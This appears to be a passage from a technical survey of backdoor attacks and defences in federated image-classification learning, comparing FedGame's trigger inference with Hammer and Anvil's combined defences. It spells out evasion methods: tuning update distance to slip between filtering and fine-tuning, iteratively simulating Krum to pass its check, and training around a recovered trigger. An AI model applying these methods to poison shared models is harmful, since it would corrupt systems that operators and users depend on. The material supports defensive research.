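During real training, the server can't calculate its reward because it has neither the clients' data nor the planted trigger. Instead, it estimates the reward by reconstructing some of the clients' images from their updates and running Neural Cleanse on the shared model to recover a trigger. It uses this trigger to estimate whether its current settings are suppressing the backdoor. If the recovered trigger differs too much from the planted one, the server may adapt its settings to the wrong trigger.

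Li and colleagues tested how much this inference helps when the server does not know the trigger. On CIFAR-10, against the learned backdoor attack, the backdoor still worked nearly 50% of the time at the end of training when the server used only triggers from its simulator. They report "nearly a 70% mitigation" with inference. If that means a 70% reduction from complete success, the backdoor would still work about 30% of the time. The test added image reconstruction and Neural Cleanse at the same time, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from trigger inversion.

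On MNIST, the defence held the learned attack to an average success rate of 21.0%, compared with 89.9% for a defence that limits updates and adds noise. Against a split trigger, it did no better than that simpler defence (22.6% versus 21.5%). On CIFAR-10, a related version held a mixed attack to a success rate of 21.4%, compared with 84.2% for the fixed combination of FLTrust and neuron clipping. That version had been trained against both parts of the mixture.

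Although the learned attack's trigger stayed fixed in these tests, the server adapted for the first 50 rounds on MNIST and the first 100 on CIFAR-10. If each round lasted ten minutes, 100 rounds would take almost 17 hours.

*Dynamic backdoor attacks against federated learning* (2020) describes a client that stamps the text "KDD" on its images as a trigger in one stage of training and switches to "ACM" in the next. A server that had adapted to "KDD" might have to start again with "ACM". But limits on update size do not depend on the trigger, so part of the server's adapted policy could still help.

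Li and colleagues prove that the policy will perform similarly against a new attack if that attack behaves much like the ones in the simulator. This guarantee is useful against variations on known attacks but offers little assurance against very different ones.

Reconstructing clients' images also undermines the privacy that federated learning offers. Li and colleagues distort the reconstructed images to protect the clients, but a company that has promised its users privacy might still be unwilling to reconstruct images at all.

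### Hammer and Anvil: defending without inferring the trigger

The server can also respond to each round without trying to identify the trigger. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests such defences against a much better-informed attacker, which knows the server's defence and its settings and sees every honest update before submitting its own.

Their theory depends on how far malicious updates are from honest ones:

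$$\delta = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{average honest update}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{average malicious update}]\,\big\|_2$$

Defences that reject unusual updates or limit their influence work best when $\delta$ is large. Fine-tuning the shared model on clean data works best when $\delta$ is small, because a weakly planted backdoor is easier to remove without damaging the model. Let $\delta_1$ be the distance above which the server stops an update, and $\delta_2$ the distance below which fine-tuning removes the backdoor. The attacker needs

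$$\delta_2 < \delta < \delta_1$$

If the server blocks updates at a distance above 8 and fine-tuning removes backdoors only from those below 5, the attacker can evade both defences with a distance of 6. If fine-tuning works up to 9, no distance evades both.

Full information helps the attacker against Krum, which accepts only the most typical update. The attacker starts with the update it would ideally send and moves it towards the average honest update. At each step, it simulates Krum to check whether the server would accept the result. After at most ten steps, it sends the most harmful version that passes. With this method, one malicious client out of 20 achieved an attack success rate of 97.34% on CIFAR-10.

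Fine-tuning alone also failed against one malicious client, which enlarged its updates to plant the backdoor more firmly. The table shows what happened when Fenaux and colleagues added fine-tuning to five other defences, counting a defence as broken when attack success passed 50%. The last two columns show results for the combined defence when it broke, or with eight malicious clients if it did not break.

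| Defence | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | With fine-tuning | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME (groups updates by direction, limits their size and adds noise) | 2 | more than 8 | 13.66% | 74.86% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.87% | 76.03% |
| Multi-Metrics (compares updates using three measures) | 4 | more than 8 | 35.51% | 79.56% |
| Limit on update size | 1 | 4 | 67.86% | 83.50% |
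| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 84.73% | 79.11% |

Three of the combinations resisted attacks by eight malicious clients out of 20, the most that Fenaux and colleagues tested. They were also resistant on MNIST and when clients had different mixtures of data. But with Multi-Metrics the backdoor still worked on more than a third of images, which is a serious weakness. Clean accuracy was also 5 to 10 points lower than the undefended model's with the same number of malicious clients.

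Fenaux and colleagues take these results as evidence that the right combination can close the gap completely. However, they designed both the attacks and the combined defence, and they assume that the best attack on the first part is also the best attack on the combination. Another team might find a stronger attack on the combination.

These defences do not depend on what the trigger looks like, so switching to a pattern that Neural Cleanse can't find doesn't help the attacker. The server also does not need 50 or 100 rounds to adapt. But comparing clients requires an honest majority, which FedGame does not need. The server must also have enough clean data for fine-tuning. In these tests that was about 2,000 images, or roughly one client's share.

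The attacker in FedGame's main experiments had to guess the recovered trigger, so a full-information attacker would be a harder test. Jia and colleagues argue that making an update look honest does not help the attacker, because the score depends on how the client's model classifies stamped images. But an attacker who knew all the honest updates could run the server's search in advance. The malicious clients could then train their models to classify images with the recovered trigger correctly while still responding to the planted one. This might work when the two triggers rely on different neurons, as they did in Trojan Square. The attacker would have to repeat the search as it adjusted its updates, because each change would alter the temporary model that the server searches.
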